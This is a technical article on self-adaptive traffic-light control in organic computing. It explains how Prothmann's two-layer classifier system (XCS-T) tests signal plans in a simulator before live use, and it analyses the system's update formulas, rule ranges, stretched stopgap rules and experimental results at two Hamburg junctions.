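# Testing new control rules in simulation before a self-adaptive system may use them

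## Why live trial and error is unsafe, and the layered answer

A self-adaptive system changes its own settings or behaviour at run time in response to what it observes. For example, a traffic light might work out new green times when the traffic at its junction fits none of its schedules. Such a system has to keep learning while in service, and its mistakes can cause long queues at a junction, or worse. In the 2000s, researchers in a German programme called organic computing proposed moving most of these mistakes into a simulator. A computer generates new control rules and tests them on simulated traffic, and the traffic light at the junction learns only which of the resulting rules to use.

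Learning is needed because traffic lights normally run on fixed signal plans. A plan sets the length of the cycle and the green times for each signal group, a set of lights that share their wiring and so always show the same colour. An engineer calculates a few plans from past traffic counts, typically for the day, the night and the peak hours, and a clock switches between them. Prothmann (2011), in *Organic Traffic Control*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe and the main published account of the scheme, gives an example of when fixed plans fail. When Germany played England in the football World Cup on Sunday 27 June 2010, traffic on the Südtangente, an arterial road in Karlsruhe, fell drastically during the match and was slightly heavier than usual for the rest of the day, because people had moved their trips. A junction on such a road then has flows that fit none of its plans. Strikes, accidents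 and bad weather have similar effects, often with little or no notice. Traffic also changes slowly over the years, so a fixed plan fits it less and less, and somebody has to review the plan. Prothmann concludes that junctions should find their signal plans at run time.

This is a typical aim of organic computing. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, define an organic system as a technical system with sensors and actuators that adapts by itself to current conditions and keeps improving its own usefulness. The running system makes decisions that an engineer used to make at the design stage. They add that an organic system need not outperform a conventional one in normal operation, contrary to a common misunderstanding, but it should return to acceptable performance sooner after a disturbance.

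The controlled system is the working equipment that the learner observes and adjusts, here the traffic light. A situation is the measured state of that system, here the traffic flow of each signal group in vehicles per hour. A rule pairs a range of situations with an action, here a signal plan, and includes estimates of how well the action works. A rule for a small junction might be: if 500 to 700 vehicles an hour arrive at group 1 and 200 to 400 at group 2, use a 70-second cycle with 40 and 20 seconds of green; the estimated average delay is 25 seconds. Delay is the extra time a vehicle takes to pass the stop line, compared with an unhindered passage.

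### How a classifier system learns by trial

A learning classifier system is a program that keeps a population of such rules, scores them by the reward their actions bring, and normally breeds new ones itself. Engineers can read the rules, which is one reason the method appealed to traffic researchers. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, traces the method from John Holland's work in the 1970s to XCS, which Stewart Wilson published in 1995 and which became the standard version.

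In each step XCS collects every rule whose range contains the current situation. These rules may propose different actions, so XCS calculates an average predicted payoff for each action, in which the more reliable rules weigh more. It then either takes the action with the highest average or picks one at random. Bull puts the usual chance of a random pick at one half per trial. The controlled system carries out the action and a reward comes back. In the simplest case, where every action earns its reward at once, XCS corrects the prediction of each matching rule that had proposed the action:

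ρ ← ρ + β (P − ρ)

Here ρ is the rule's prediction, P is the payoff received, and β is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A similar formula updates an estimate of the rule's prediction error. A rule's fitness rises as its error falls relative to its competitors' errors.

XCS creates new rules in two ways. If no rule covers the current situation, it adds at least one that does, with a random action. It also runs a genetic search from time to time, which picks two fit rules from those that led to the last action, recombines and mutates them, and adds the offspring to the population. When the population is full, XCS deletes rules, preferably weak ones and those in crowded regions.

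Two features of this procedure cause trouble on a live system. Fitness in XCS depends on accuracy, not the size of the reward, so a rule that correctly predicts a terrible result counts as a good rule. As Bull explains, Wilson wanted a complete and accurate map of what every action does in every situation, so XCS also has to try the bad actions.

It also has to try them more than once. With a learning rate of 0.2, each use of a rule closes a fifth of the gap between its predicted and actual payoff, so three uses remove only about half of an overestimate. Prothmann's main criticism of XCS and its relatives as junction controllers is that they repeat bad actions several times before learning that they are bad. Each repetition is also slow, because the system can't measure the delay under a signal plan until the plan has run for at least one cycle, which takes about a minute. There are thousands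 of possible plans, and trying a thousand of them for one minute each would take almost 17 hours, during which the traffic would have to stay the same.

### Two kinds of harm

Unsafe exploration means trying an action on the live system that breaks a hard constraint or makes performance unacceptably bad. The organic computing scheme guards against each of these harms in a different way.

At a junction, the most serious breach of a hard constraint is a green light for two streams of traffic that cross each other. Other breaches include leaving out the clearing time between one stream and the next, and showing a green for less than the permitted minimum. Prothmann does not rely on learning or simulation to prevent these breaches. The device that switches the lamps keeps its built-in safety mechanisms whatever settings it receives, and a traffic engineer specifies beforehand which settings the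 learner may change and within what limits. In Prothmann's experiments on single junctions, the learner changes the cycle length and the durations of the phases (sets of signal groups that have green together). It cannot regroup or reorder the phases, so no choice of durations can give two crossing streams green at the same time.

This protection would work just as well without a simulator. A learner that tried random durations on the street, within the same limits, would also never show conflicting greens. Any safety the simulator adds is protection against poor performance.

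Live trial and error is dangerous at a traffic junction because a legal signal plan can still perform very badly. Suppose a lane could pass 1,800 vehicles in an hour of constant green. In a 70-second cycle, it passes about 771 vehicles an hour with 30 seconds of effective green and about 514 with 20 seconds. If 600 vehicles arrive each hour, the longer green clears them, but the shorter one leaves a queue that grows by about 86 vehicles an hour. When the lane can clear its arriving traffic, there is no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable delay, and a traffic engineer has to decide what the learner should aim for. Prothmann uses the average delay per vehicle over the whole junction. Researchers in this field judge a system by how fast it returns to acceptable performance, so it is awkward if a learner's own experiments push the system out of that range.

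### Three simpler options

Before he settled on two layers, Prothmann considered three ways of using a classifier system more or less as it stands.

One option was to let the learner explore on the street. Prothmann rules this out on the grounds that random rules would drastically increase delays in the vast majority of cases. The strength of this objection depends on how many actions the learner can choose from. Other researchers had already used classifier systems to control simulated junctions, and Prothmann reports that an XCS-based controller performed about as well as conventional ones. But those junctions had only two phases, and the learner's choice could be as small as whether to end or extend the current green. With so few actions, a wrong choice does little harm and can soon be detected. A full signal plan for a real junction allows far more wrong choices.

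XCS could instead do its ordinary exploring in a simulator and use the results on the street. This removes the harm to road users, as Prothmann accepts, but he objects that the exploration has no direction. XCS would still create rules at random and rely on rewards to identify the good ones, which would take a long time with thousands of plans to choose from. The reason to use a dedicated evolutionary search, which breeds and selects plans for one given situation, is therefore speed. The simulator would give the same protection against bad experiments with either method.

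That leaves learning everything at design time, in a test period before the junction goes into service, as engineers often do with learning controllers. This works if the test period can cover every situation the system will ever meet. Historical counts make that feasible for ordinary weekdays, but covering long-term changes in traffic and the effects of unforeseen events takes serious effort, and these are the cases for which the junction needed to learn. Tomforde and colleagues likewise do not consider elaborate advance training an option for organic systems in general.

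Prothmann gives no measurements to support these arguments. The argument against exploring on the street hardly needs any, but the one against ordinary exploration in simulation is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how fast the simulator runs, and computers have become much faster since 2011.

In another Karlsruhe thesis, *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, Richter (2009) examined a further option, splitting the learning task into smaller parts for several classifier systems to work on in parallel. He found that the gain in speed depends largely on how the designer splits the task. Prothmann adds that the learner's errors still reach the controlled system, so faster learning of this kind can supplement a simulator but not replace it.

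### The two layers

The scheme he adopted grew out of the work of two research groups, Hartmut Schmeck's in Karlsruhe and Christian Müller-Schloer's in Hannover. According to Tomforde and colleagues, the term organic computing comes from a workshop of the German computer science society in November 2002, and the German Research Foundation funded a programme under that name from 2005 to 2011. Traffic lights were an early application. Rochner and Müller-Schloer (2004), in *Adaptive decentralized and collaborative control of traffic lights*, proposed a small computer at every junction that communicates with its neighbours and adapts itself to let through as much local traffic as possible. Rochner, Prothmann and colleagues (2006), in *An organic architecture for traffic light controllers*, a joint paper of the two groups, presented a controller that adapts quickly to changed traffic and also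 learns new control strategies by itself when necessary. The scheme's two layers divide these jobs, so it dates from about 2006. By 2009 Richter was describing the division explicitly, with one level that learns on-line and another that compares strategies in a simulated model without acting in the real environment. Testing on a model while the real system runs was an older idea, known in robotics as anytime learning.

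In the traffic version, the live layer selects rules for the running junction and updates their scores from measured results. The offline layer creates new rules by evolutionary search in a simulator while the junction runs. It is offline only in the sense that its experiments do not affect the traffic. Both layers can run on a small computer at the junction. Detectors such as wire loops under the road surface supply the computer with traffic counts.

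Suppose the small junction described above has its usual 600 vehicles an hour at group 1 and 300 at group 2. The live layer handles this case without the offline layer. It finds the rule that covers these flows and activates that rule's plan, which has the 70-second cycle. After a few cycles it receives the vehicles' actual delay, say 28 seconds where the rule predicted 25, and raises the prediction slightly.

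Then the football match begins, and the flow at group 1 drops to 250, which no rule covers. The live layer passes the two measured flows, 250 and 300, to the offline layer, which sets its simulator to the same flows. The evolutionary search generates candidate plans, the simulator estimates the delay under each, and the better plans serve as parents for the next round. After some minutes the search stops, and the offline layer returns the best plan with its simulated delay. The live layer turns this into a rule whose range is a band around the measured flows, whose action is the new plan, and whose first prediction is the simulated delay. The next time the flows fall within that range, the junction can apply the rule at once.

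The live layer sends only the measured flows to the offline layer, which returns a plan and an estimate of its performance. The delays measured on the street stay in the live layer, which uses them to correct the rules' scores but not the simulator.

This arrangement removes two of the behaviors that make standard XCS dangerous. The live layer does not invent actions, because all new plans come from the offline layer, and it does not choose at random, because it always takes the plan with the best predicted result. Prothmann calls his modified classifier system XCS-T and describes its combination with the offline layer as the first successful implementation of two-level learning for a technical system. His experiments used simulation models of two junctions in Hamburg, so the live junction was simulated too.

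The safety claim for the scheme is that only rules tested in the simulator reach the live system. Prothmann writes in his introduction that two-level learning "avoids costly explorations in the environment", but when discussing earlier traffic controllers he says it serves to "widely eliminate" the effects of learning mistakes. The more cautious wording fits the design better, because the simulator tests a signal plan under one set of flows, while a rule applies that plan to a range of flows around them. The junction also needs a plan to run during the minutes before the search finishes, when it has no tested rule for the current traffic.

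## How the live system chooses among tested rules and corrects them

The ranges of tested rules can overlap, so the live layer may have several signal plans to choose from. It must also check whether a plan performs as well at the junction as it did in the simulator. XCS-T, the modified classifier system in the live layer, handles both tasks in a loop that takes a few minutes.

### Choosing a plan

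The live layer counts the vehicles that each signal group has served in the last ten cycles and converts the counts to vehicles per hour. Prothmann also looked at a two-cycle window, which registers a change in traffic sooner but reacts too strongly when a few vehicles happen to arrive together. With a 70-second cycle, the ten-cycle window covers almost 12 minutes, so when traffic rises steeply, the measured flow lags behind the real one and the live layer chooses a plan for lighter traffic than is arriving. Prothmann describes a simple forecast that could partly compensate for this lag by extending the latest trend. It works a few minutes ahead but gets worse over longer periods, and he left forecasting out to keep the system simple.

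A rule matches if every measured flow lies between the rule's lower and upper limits for its group. At K3, the larger of the two Hamburg junctions in Prothmann's tests, a rule has to match ten flows at once.

If the matching rules propose different plans, XCS-T averages the predictions for each plan as standard XCS does, weighting each prediction ρ by the rule's fitness F:

predicted value of a plan = Σ (F × ρ) / Σ F

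Suppose two rules propose the same plan. One predicts a delay of 22 seconds and has a fitness of 0.6, while the other predicts 28 seconds and has a fitness of 0.2. The plan's predicted delay is the average of the two predictions weighted by fitness, which is 23.5 seconds. XCS-T compares these averages across plans and always chooses the plan with the lowest one.

If only one matching rule proposes a plan, its fitness cancels out of the formula, and the average equals that rule's prediction. This rarely matters in ordinary XCS, where many rules share a handful of actions, but XCS-T has so many possible signal plans that few rules share one, apart from a rule and the stretched copies of it that the live layer makes for unfamiliar traffic. Prothmann gives every new rule a starting fitness of only 0.01, which he calls pessimistic. By the formula, however, this low fitness has no effect when no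 other matching rule proposes the new rule's plan, so the rule's simulated delay counts as much as a delay that the live layer has measured a hundred times.

Most of this procedure comes from XCS, and the main changes are removals. XCS-T drops random rule creation, exploratory choices and the genetic operators, so it never recombines or mutates the rules it already has. It also omits subsumption, in which XCS deletes a narrow rule if a broader and sufficiently accurate one proposes the same action. Prothmann saw little to gain from subsumption with so many different plans, and the narrow rule is a useful fallback if conditions change. The main purpose of fitness in XCS is to select parents, which XCS-T doesn't need, but fitness still affects the averages above and the deletion of rules.

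### Measuring the result

The chosen plan stays in force for at least a set number of cycles, which Prothmann calls the activation interval. The live layer then calculates the average delay at the junction from the delays of the signal groups, weighted by their flows:

t = Σ (flow × delay) / Σ flow

If 600 vehicles an hour wait 20 seconds each and 300 wait 35 seconds, the average is 25 seconds. This average gives little weight to a quiet side street, so a plan can score well even if the few drivers there wait a long time. Prothmann lets a traffic engineer choose other weights or add further aims, such as short queues where there is little room. But the engineer must combine all the aims into a single number, because the live layer selects plans automatically and has no way to balance the aims itself.

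Delay is also harder to measure than flow. A detector at the stop line can count vehicles, but to calculate their delay the system needs the number of vehicles queuing at each moment. This requires cameras or more detectors further up the road, and possibly a traffic model for the part of the queue they don't cover. For junctions with fixed green times, Prothmann suggests Webster's formula as a cheaper alternative. This standard approximation estimates delay from the measured flows and the green times.

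This would require fewer detectors, but it would weaken the feedback considerably, because the live layer would correct its rules with a calculated delay instead of an observed one. If the offline layer used the same formula to evaluate its candidate plans, as it did in some of Prothmann's experiments, the two delay figures would differ only because the flows differed. An error in the formula would affect both figures, so comparing them would not reveal it. The live layer can therefore check the simulator only if it has an independent measurement of the delay.

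### Correcting the scores

Because XCS maximizes payoff and delay should be low, XCS-T defines the payoff P as a large constant minus the measured delay. The constant cancels out of the corrections, so the examples here use seconds of delay directly.

Every matching rule that proposed the chosen plan receives the same three corrections, in this order:

ε ← ε + β (|P − ρ| − ε)

ρ ← ρ + β (P − ρ)

F ← F + β (κ′ − F)

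As before, ρ is the rule's prediction and β the learning rate, while ε is the rule's estimate of its own prediction error. The quantity κ′ is the rule's relative accuracy, which XCS-T works out in two steps. A rule with an error below a tolerance ε₀ gets an accuracy κ of 1. For a larger error, the accuracy follows a formula that Bull gives for XCS:

κ = α (ε₀ / ε)^ν

XCS-T then divides the rule's accuracy by the sum of the accuracies of all rules receiving the correction, and the result is κ′.

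Prothmann set the learning rate to 0.2, the tolerance to 2 seconds, α to 0.1 and ν to 5. With these values, accuracy drops steeply beyond the tolerance, so a rule with an error of 4 seconds has an accuracy of about 0.003. He chose the tolerance for the traffic problem, took the other three values from standard XCS practice, and kept all four constant in his tests. A higher learning rate would correct mistakes faster but make the predictions fluctuate more. At 0.2, the random scatter in a prediction settles at about a third of the scatter in single measurements, if successive measurements are independent.

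Suppose the simulator estimated a delay of 21 seconds for a new plan, and the delay at the junction is 27 seconds every time. The rule starts with Prothmann's initial error estimate of 25 seconds, which is deliberately far too high. The three formulas then give these values:

| Uses of the rule | Predicted delay | Remaining gap | Error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 s | 6.0 s | 25.0 s |
| 1 | 22.2 s | 4.8 s | 21.2 s |
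| 5 | 25.0 s | 2.0 s | 10.6 s |
| 10 | 26.4 s | 0.6 s | 4.3 s |
| 15 | 26.8 s | 0.2 s | 1.7 s |

The prediction is roughly right after five uses and nearly exact after ten. The error estimate takes longer to fall, so the rule does not count as accurate until its fifteenth use. Most of this delay is due to the estimate's high starting value, since even a rule with a perfect prediction would need twelve uses. At a real junction the measurements would also vary, so the error estimate would level off at the typical size of that variation.

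When only one rule proposes a plan, its fitness measures how often the live layer has used it, regardless of its accuracy. The rule's accuracy is then the whole sum, so κ′ is always 1, however wrong the prediction. Its fitness rises from 0.01 to about 0.68 after five uses and 0.89 after ten.

### Young rules

Standard XCS usually corrects new rules faster than this. Brownlee's *Learning Classifier System*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a program based on Martin Butz and Stewart Wilson's 2002 description of XCS. While a rule has fewer than 1/β uses, the program calculates its prediction and error estimate as plain averages over the measurements so far. With a learning rate (β) of 0.2, this covers the first four uses. The first measurement replaces the starting value, so in the example the prediction would jump from 21 to 27 seconds after one use. The error estimate would fall to 6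 seconds after the first use and to 1.5 seconds after the fourth. Bull describes the same kind of averaging, but only for fitness.

It is unclear whether XCS-T works this way. Prothmann states that it updates the three scores with the formulas above, which contain no averaging. But he also describes this part of XCS as largely unchanged and refers readers to the XCS literature for details, so his program may well have included the averaging. The figures in the table hold only if it did not.

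Leaving averaging out makes sense because the starting prediction in XCS-T comes from a simulation or a delay formula, while the first measurement covers only a cycle or two of real traffic. In ordinary XCS the starting prediction is usually arbitrary, so nothing is lost when the first measurement overwrites it. If a plan's predicted delay of 21 seconds is correct, but a group of vehicles arrives at a bad moment and pushes the first measurement to 33, averaging would change the prediction to 33, while the plain formula would raise it only to 23.4.

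### How long to run each plan

A longer activation interval gives a more reliable measurement but makes the junction slower to react when traffic changes. Prothmann tested intervals of one, two and three cycles at junction K3 with simulated traffic from 6 a.m. to noon. Each run started without any rules, and he averaged the results over ten runs. The offline layer used Webster's formula to evaluate its plans in this test.

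| Activation interval | Average delay | Rules in the population | Searches by the offline layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 22.9 s | 121.3 | 70.0 |
| 2 cycles | 23.0 s | 93.5 | 53.0 |
| 3 cycles | 23.8 s | 79.3 | 43.6 |

The live layer made a decision every 1.2 minutes on average with the shortest interval and every 3.6 minutes with the longest. It often kept the plan it had: the plan changed only every 3.3, 6 and 7.2 minutes respectively. With all three intervals it chose long cycles in heavy traffic and short ones in light traffic, as an engineer would. (Every change of phase costs some time, and longer cycles have fewer changes per hour.)

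Prothmann recommends an interval of two cycles. One cycle reduces the delay by just 0.1 seconds but needs 32% more searches, and three cycles make the delay noticeably longer.

The test is better evidence of how quickly the junction should react than of how well it measures. At two cycles per decision, the live layer makes about 150 decisions in six hours. By noon it has more than 90 rules, so it has used each one less than twice on average. Some rules get more use than others, and one decision can correct several rules if they share a plan, but most rules cannot have come close to the five uses needed to remove two thirds of an error. Better measurements therefore had little chance to help in a single morning.

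By the same arithmetic, the live layer corrects little at first. With the plain formula, a rule still has 80% of its original error after one use and 64% after two. On the first morning, the choice between plans therefore depends mostly on the offline layer's estimates, and live measurements begin to affect it only after the same traffic has returned several times. If XCS-T did average the first few measurements, they would affect the choice much sooner, but chance would also have more influence.

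### Deleting rules

The live layer deletes rules only when the population exceeds its limit, which Prothmann initially set at 200. At K7, the smaller junction, the population exceeded the limit early on the second simulated day. The layer chooses which rules to delete using a method from XCS. It is more likely to delete a rule if many other rules usually propose the same plan alongside it. The probability rises further if the rule has been used at least 20 times and its fitness is below a tenth of the population's average.

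Prothmann relies on this to remove inaccurate rules, especially stretched ones. It should work when a stretched rule and its original both match, because XCS-T then compares their accuracy directly. It works less well for a rule that is usually the only one to propose its plan. Such a rule has a fitness of about 0.99 after 20 uses, far above the threshold, even if its predictions are poor.

Because fitness depends on accuracy, the live layer also isn't especially likely to delete a rule that correctly predicts a delay of 60 seconds. Keeping the rule does no harm as long as a better plan matches the same traffic, since the live layer will choose the better plan.

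### What greedy choice cannot correct

Greedy choice means always taking the option with the best prediction. It protects road users from deliberate experiments, but it also determines which of the simulator's mistakes the live layer can detect. The limits below follow from the algorithm, and the numbers come from worked examples, not measurements.

If the simulator overrates a plan, the error shows up because the live layer uses the plan. Suppose plan A has a predicted delay of 21 seconds but an actual delay of 27, while plan B's predicted delay of 24 seconds is correct. The live layer chooses A and raises A's predicted delay after each use. After the fourth use, the prediction reaches 24.5 seconds and the live layer switches to B. If each use lasts two cycles, drivers over a period of roughly ten minutes have each waited about three seconds longer than they would have under B.

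If the simulator overestimates a plan's delay, the live layer may never correct the error. Suppose plan C has a predicted delay of 30 seconds but its actual delay would be 22. As long as plan B matches the same traffic and has a predicted delay of 24 seconds, the live layer will not choose C, and it corrects only the rules it uses. Standard XCS would eventually pick C at random and correct its prediction. XCS-T can correct C only if C also matches some traffic where no other plan has a better prediction, or if B gets worse.

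This imbalance is mostly acceptable for the sake of safety. An overrated plan causes extra delay until the live layer corrects it, while the junction only misses an improvement if a plan is underrated.

A temporary disturbance can have a similar effect on a plan that was rated correctly. Suppose the live layer correctly predicts a delay of 21 seconds for plan A and 30 for plan B. Then an accident blocks an exit for about ten minutes, and every plan produces a delay of 60 seconds while the measured flows stay within range of both rules. The live layer makes four decisions in this time, and the plain formula raises A's predicted delay to 40 seconds and B's to 36. When the exit is clear again, the live layer chooses B, measures 30 seconds, and lowers B's prediction further. A's prediction stays at 40 seconds, so the junction keeps using the worse plan for this traffic.

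The most serious limit appears when only one rule matches, because the live layer can measure a long delay and correct the prediction but has no other plan to switch to. If the simulator estimated 21 seconds and the actual delay is 50, the prediction rises towards 50 and the plan stays in use. Having only one matching rule was probably common in the test of activation intervals. With an interval of two cycles, there were 53 searches in about 150 decisions, so roughly a third of the decisions found no matching rule, and many of the others probably found only one.

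As Prothmann describes XCS-T, the live layer requests a new search only when no rule matches the traffic, so a rule that matches but performs badly in effect prevents the search that might find a better one. A search can still follow indirectly if the population is full and the live layer happens to delete the rule, because the same traffic will then match no rule the next time it occurs.

ZCS, the classifier system that Stewart Wilson published the year before XCS, could already create a new rule in response to poor results. Bull describes how it created a rule if none matched or if the combined strength of the matching rules, which reflects the reward they have earned, fell below a threshold. Setting such a threshold for traffic would take some care, because a delay of 40 seconds may be dreadful at night and the best possible result in the rush hour. It would make more sense to compare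 the measured delay with the simulated one for the same rule and start a search when they differ too much.

It is uncertain whether any later version of XCS-T did this. Sven Tomforde, who had worked with Prothmann on the traffic controller, co-wrote *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Reichhuber and Tomforde, 2022), which still lists related weaknesses in the classifier systems that self-adaptive systems use: they create rules only where they happen to receive input, have no controlled way to explore, and make no use of what they could learn from failed attempts. The paper proposes that a learner should monitor its own rules, find regions where results are poor or its rules have had little use, and generate better rules for them. The learner could also predict which situations are likely to come next and check in advance whether it has suitable rules. This would address the trigger directly,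 but the paper is a research plan without experiments, and it discusses a general version of XCS rather than XCS-T.

A better trigger would also solve only part of the problem. It would help if the first search had found a poor plan by chance, or if the rule was applying its plan to flows fairly different from the simulated ones. But if the simulator models the junction wrongly, a second search for the same flows would probably return nearly the same plan with the same optimistic estimate, because the offline layer never receives the delays the live layer measured.

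## What happens when no tested rule fits the situation

Traffic rarely repeats the exact flows used in a simulation, so a rule that applied only to those flows would be almost useless. Prothmann therefore gives every new rule a range around them. When the traffic falls outside all existing ranges, the live layer widens one of them as a stopgap. In both cases, the junction runs a plan that the simulator has not tested under the current flows.

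### The range of a new rule

For each signal group, the range extends from the measured flow M by a tolerance w in both directions:

range = [max(M − w, 0), min(M + w, C)]

C is the group's capacity, the largest number of vehicles per hour it can serve. The tolerance w is a fixed number of vehicles per hour per lane, multiplied by the group's number of lanes. With a tolerance of 60 per lane, a rule created for 400 vehicles per hour on a single lane covers flows from 340 to 460. For a two-lane group, the range is 280 to 520.

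Prothmann's thesis prints "min" in the lower limit too, but the limit only makes sense with "max". With "min", the lower limit would never be above zero, so the rule in the example would cover everything from an empty road to 460 vehicles an hour. Yet Prothmann says in the same passage that a new rule should match traffic similar to the measured flows.

The upper limit C stops the system from using a rule when there is more traffic than the rule's plan can clear. If a lane could pass 1,800 vehicles in an hour of constant green, 17 seconds of green in a 70-second cycle would let through 437 vehicles an hour, so the rule's range would end at 437 instead of 460.

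But delay starts to rise well before a lane reaches its capacity. With 24 seconds of green, the same lane could serve 617 vehicles an hour, and the range would keep its full width. Webster's formula then gives a delay of about 21 seconds at 340 vehicles an hour, 22.5 seconds at 400 and 25 seconds at 460. A rule has only one predicted delay for its whole range, and a prediction of 22.5 seconds would be almost 3 seconds too low at the upper end, which is more than the 2 seconds XCS-T tolerates in an accurate rule.

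Several flows at a junction can be near the edge of their ranges at the same time. K3 has ten flows, so even if each group had only one lane, the total traffic could exceed the simulated total by up to 600 vehicles an hour and still match the rule. This extreme is unlikely, but flows tend to rise together in the morning.

### Choosing the tolerance

Prothmann tested three tolerances at K3 with the same set-up as for the activation intervals, and each plan ran for at least two cycles.

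| Tolerance per lane | Average delay | Rules in the population | Searches by the offline layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 vehicles/h | 22.7 s | 158.1 | 85.1 |
| 60 vehicles/h | 23.0 s | 93.5 | 53.0 |
| 80 vehicles/h | 23.7 s | 61.2 | 36.1 |

He recommends a tolerance of 60. The narrower setting reduces the delay by only 0.3 seconds but needs about 60% more searches. The wider one adds 0.7 seconds.

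Raising the tolerance from 40 to 80 increased the average delay by one second, or about 4%. Applying a plan to neighbouring flows therefore did little harm on average, although short periods of long delay may not show up in a six-hour average.

The test probably makes the narrow ranges look better than they would with a traffic simulation, because Webster's formula is much faster to calculate. Narrow ranges leave more traffic without a matching rule, and a simulation-based search takes several minutes, during which the junction must use a stopgap. Prothmann also used the tolerance of 60 in his simulator-based runs.

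### Stretching the nearest rule

When no rule matches, the live layer requests a search and finds a temporary plan as follows:

1. For each rule, it calculates the distance between the current flows and the flows for which the offline layer optimised the rule's plan. This is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
2. It copies the nearest rule and stretches the copy's ranges just far enough to include the current flows. The original rule stays as it was.
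3. It calculates how many vehicles each signal group can serve under the copied plan. If any current flow exceeds this capacity, it discards the copy and tries the next nearest rule.
4. If no rule passes this check, the junction runs a default plan.

Prothmann's reason for choosing the nearest rule is that a plan optimised for similar traffic is the most likely to work well.

On the afternoon of the football match, the small junction with two signal groups measures 250 vehicles an hour at group 1 and 300 at group 2. Its usual rule, with the 70-second cycle, was made for 600 and 300 vehicles and covers 500 to 700 at group 1 and 200 to 400 at group 2. Suppose it also has a rule for quiet Sundays, made for 300 and 150 vehicles, with a 50-second cycle and 8 seconds of green for group 2. The Sunday rule is nearer to the measured traffic, at a distance of 158 compared with 350. But its plan can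 serve only 288 vehicles an hour at group 2, so the live layer rejects it. The 70-second plan can serve 514 and passes. The live layer copies this rule and widens the copy's range so that it covers 250 to 700 vehicles at group 1.

The capacity check is a simple calculation that does not use the simulator. It confirms that the plan can clear the traffic but does not estimate how long drivers will wait. In the example, group 1 keeps its 40 seconds of green even though less than half the usual traffic arrives, so drivers at group 2 wait longer than necessary.

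The check can also go wrong in heavy traffic. A detector at the stop line counts vehicles as they leave, so once a queue has formed, it can count only as many as the current plan lets through. The measured flow is then lower than the real demand, and the live layer may approve a plan that cannot clear the queue.

Prothmann does not describe any check of the default plan against the current traffic flows. The junction needs this plan at least once, at the start of the first day, when there are no rules to copy.

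### After the search

Under this design, a stopgap for one situation can prevent the testing of plans for others, because the copy stays in the population after the offline layer has delivered a plan for the new flows. In the example, the stretched copy also covers a flow of 450 vehicles at group 1, which lies between the usual traffic and the traffic during the match. The simulator has not evaluated any plan for flows near 450, but if such a flow occurs later, the copy matches it and the live layer does not request a search.

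The live layer can also choose a stretched copy over a properly tested rule. Prothmann mentions no adjustment to the copy's predicted delay, so the copy presumably starts with the original rule's prediction, which is usually too low if that rule was made for lighter traffic. Suppose a copy has a predicted delay of 21 seconds, but its actual delay in the heavier traffic is 31 seconds. The search finds a better plan with a simulated delay of 26 seconds, but the live layer still chooses the copy because 21 is lower. With the plain correction formula, the copy's prediction rises above 26 seconds only after its fourth use. Some of these uses happen while the search is still running, and the rest postpone the switch to the better plan.

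Prothmann acknowledges that stretched rules may cause longer delays than necessary, and that the live layer notices their inaccuracy only after using them.

Untested plans can also arise without any stretched rule when neighbouring junctions coordinate their lights in a green wave. The junctions must share a cycle length, so they all adopt the longest cycle that any of them would use on its own, and each lengthens its phases in proportion. A 70-second plan with 40 and 20 seconds of green, and 10 seconds for the changes between phases, would become a 90-second plan with about 53 and 27 seconds of green. The offline layer has not evaluated this longer plan, but the risk is fairly small. The longer cycle can serve slightly more vehicles per hour, and Prothmann points out that delay increases only slowly when a cycle is longer than its optimum.

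### How often the junction ran untested combinations

Prothmann does not report how often stretched rules controlled the traffic, but his results allow a rough estimate. In his main experiments, each simulated day ran from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., and the rule population was empty at the start of the first day. For the runs with simulator-based searches, he raised the population limit so that the population could hold every rule created that day. Subtracting the number of searches from the number of rules should therefore give the number of rules that did not come from a search.

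| Junction | Rules, first day | Searches, first day | Rules not explained by searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | 257.4 | 130.9 | 126.5 |
| K3 | 283.2 | 145.1 | 138.1 |

If each search added one rule, about half the rules at both junctions were probably stretched copies. Prothmann did not count the copies separately, so this is inferred from the totals. It fits the procedure, which normally makes one copy and runs one search when no rule matches the situation. The second day at K3 was similar, with 49.8 searches and 96.1 additional rules. On the first day, there were about four fewer copies than searches at K7 and about seven fewer at K3. The junctions may have used the default plan in those cases.

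Half of the rules may not account for half of the running time, because the live layer may have used one copy for a few minutes and another for an hour. The number of searches is more informative, because the live layer has to use either a stretched copy or the default plan at the start of each search.

At K3, the live layer made about 150 decisions in six hours with the recommended activation interval, which would be about 325 in a 13-hour day. With 145.1 searches on the first day, roughly 45% of that day's decisions must have applied a plan to traffic outside the range of every existing rule. The share of untested combinations was higher if the live layer also chose stretched copies when they matched later.

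By the third day, searches at K3 had fallen to 32.6, about 10% of decisions. This decrease overstates the improvement, because many of the rules that now matched were probably stretched copies from the first two days.

Slow searches make the problem worse. Prothmann explains that a simulation-based search can still be running when the live layer makes its next decision. The live layer may then request another search that it would not have needed if the first had finished. With Webster's formula, K3 needed only 99.4 searches on the first day.

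The claim that only tested rules are used in live control is therefore too strong. The offline layer had tested every plan except the default plan and the plans lengthened for green waves, but often for different traffic. Despite these mismatches, the average delay at K3 on the first day was about a fifth lower than with the field plans, the plans in use at the real junction. The controller performed slightly worse than the field plans at the start of the morning peak. Prothmann attributes this to the lag in the measured flows, but stretched rules made for lighter traffic may also have contributed, and his results do not separate the two causes.

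### Interpolating between tested plans

In *Interpolation-based Classifier Generation in XCSF*, Stein, Eymüller and colleagues (2016) proposed filling gaps between rules more quickly by creating new rules from neighbouring ones. They used XCSF, a version of XCS for approximating functions. The best action in an unfamiliar situation is probably a compromise between the best actions in the surrounding situations. If the tested plans give a signal group 24 seconds of green at 400 vehicles an hour and 36 seconds at 600, interpolation would give it 27 seconds at 450, whereas copying the nearest rule and widening it to cover 450 would leave it at 24.

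Reichhuber and Tomforde say interpolation is much faster than an evolutionary search in a simulator, but they give no figures. It also works without a digital twin, their term for a simulation model of the running system. However, they note that it assumes the best action changes gradually from one situation to the next.

This assumption is plausible for Prothmann's single junctions, where only the cycle length and phase durations vary. It would fail if the best plans for light and heavy traffic had their phases in different orders, because no plan lies halfway between two orders. The same research group returned to traffic lights in *Dealing with unforeseen situations in the context of self-adaptive urban traffic control* (Stein, Tomforde and colleagues, 2016).

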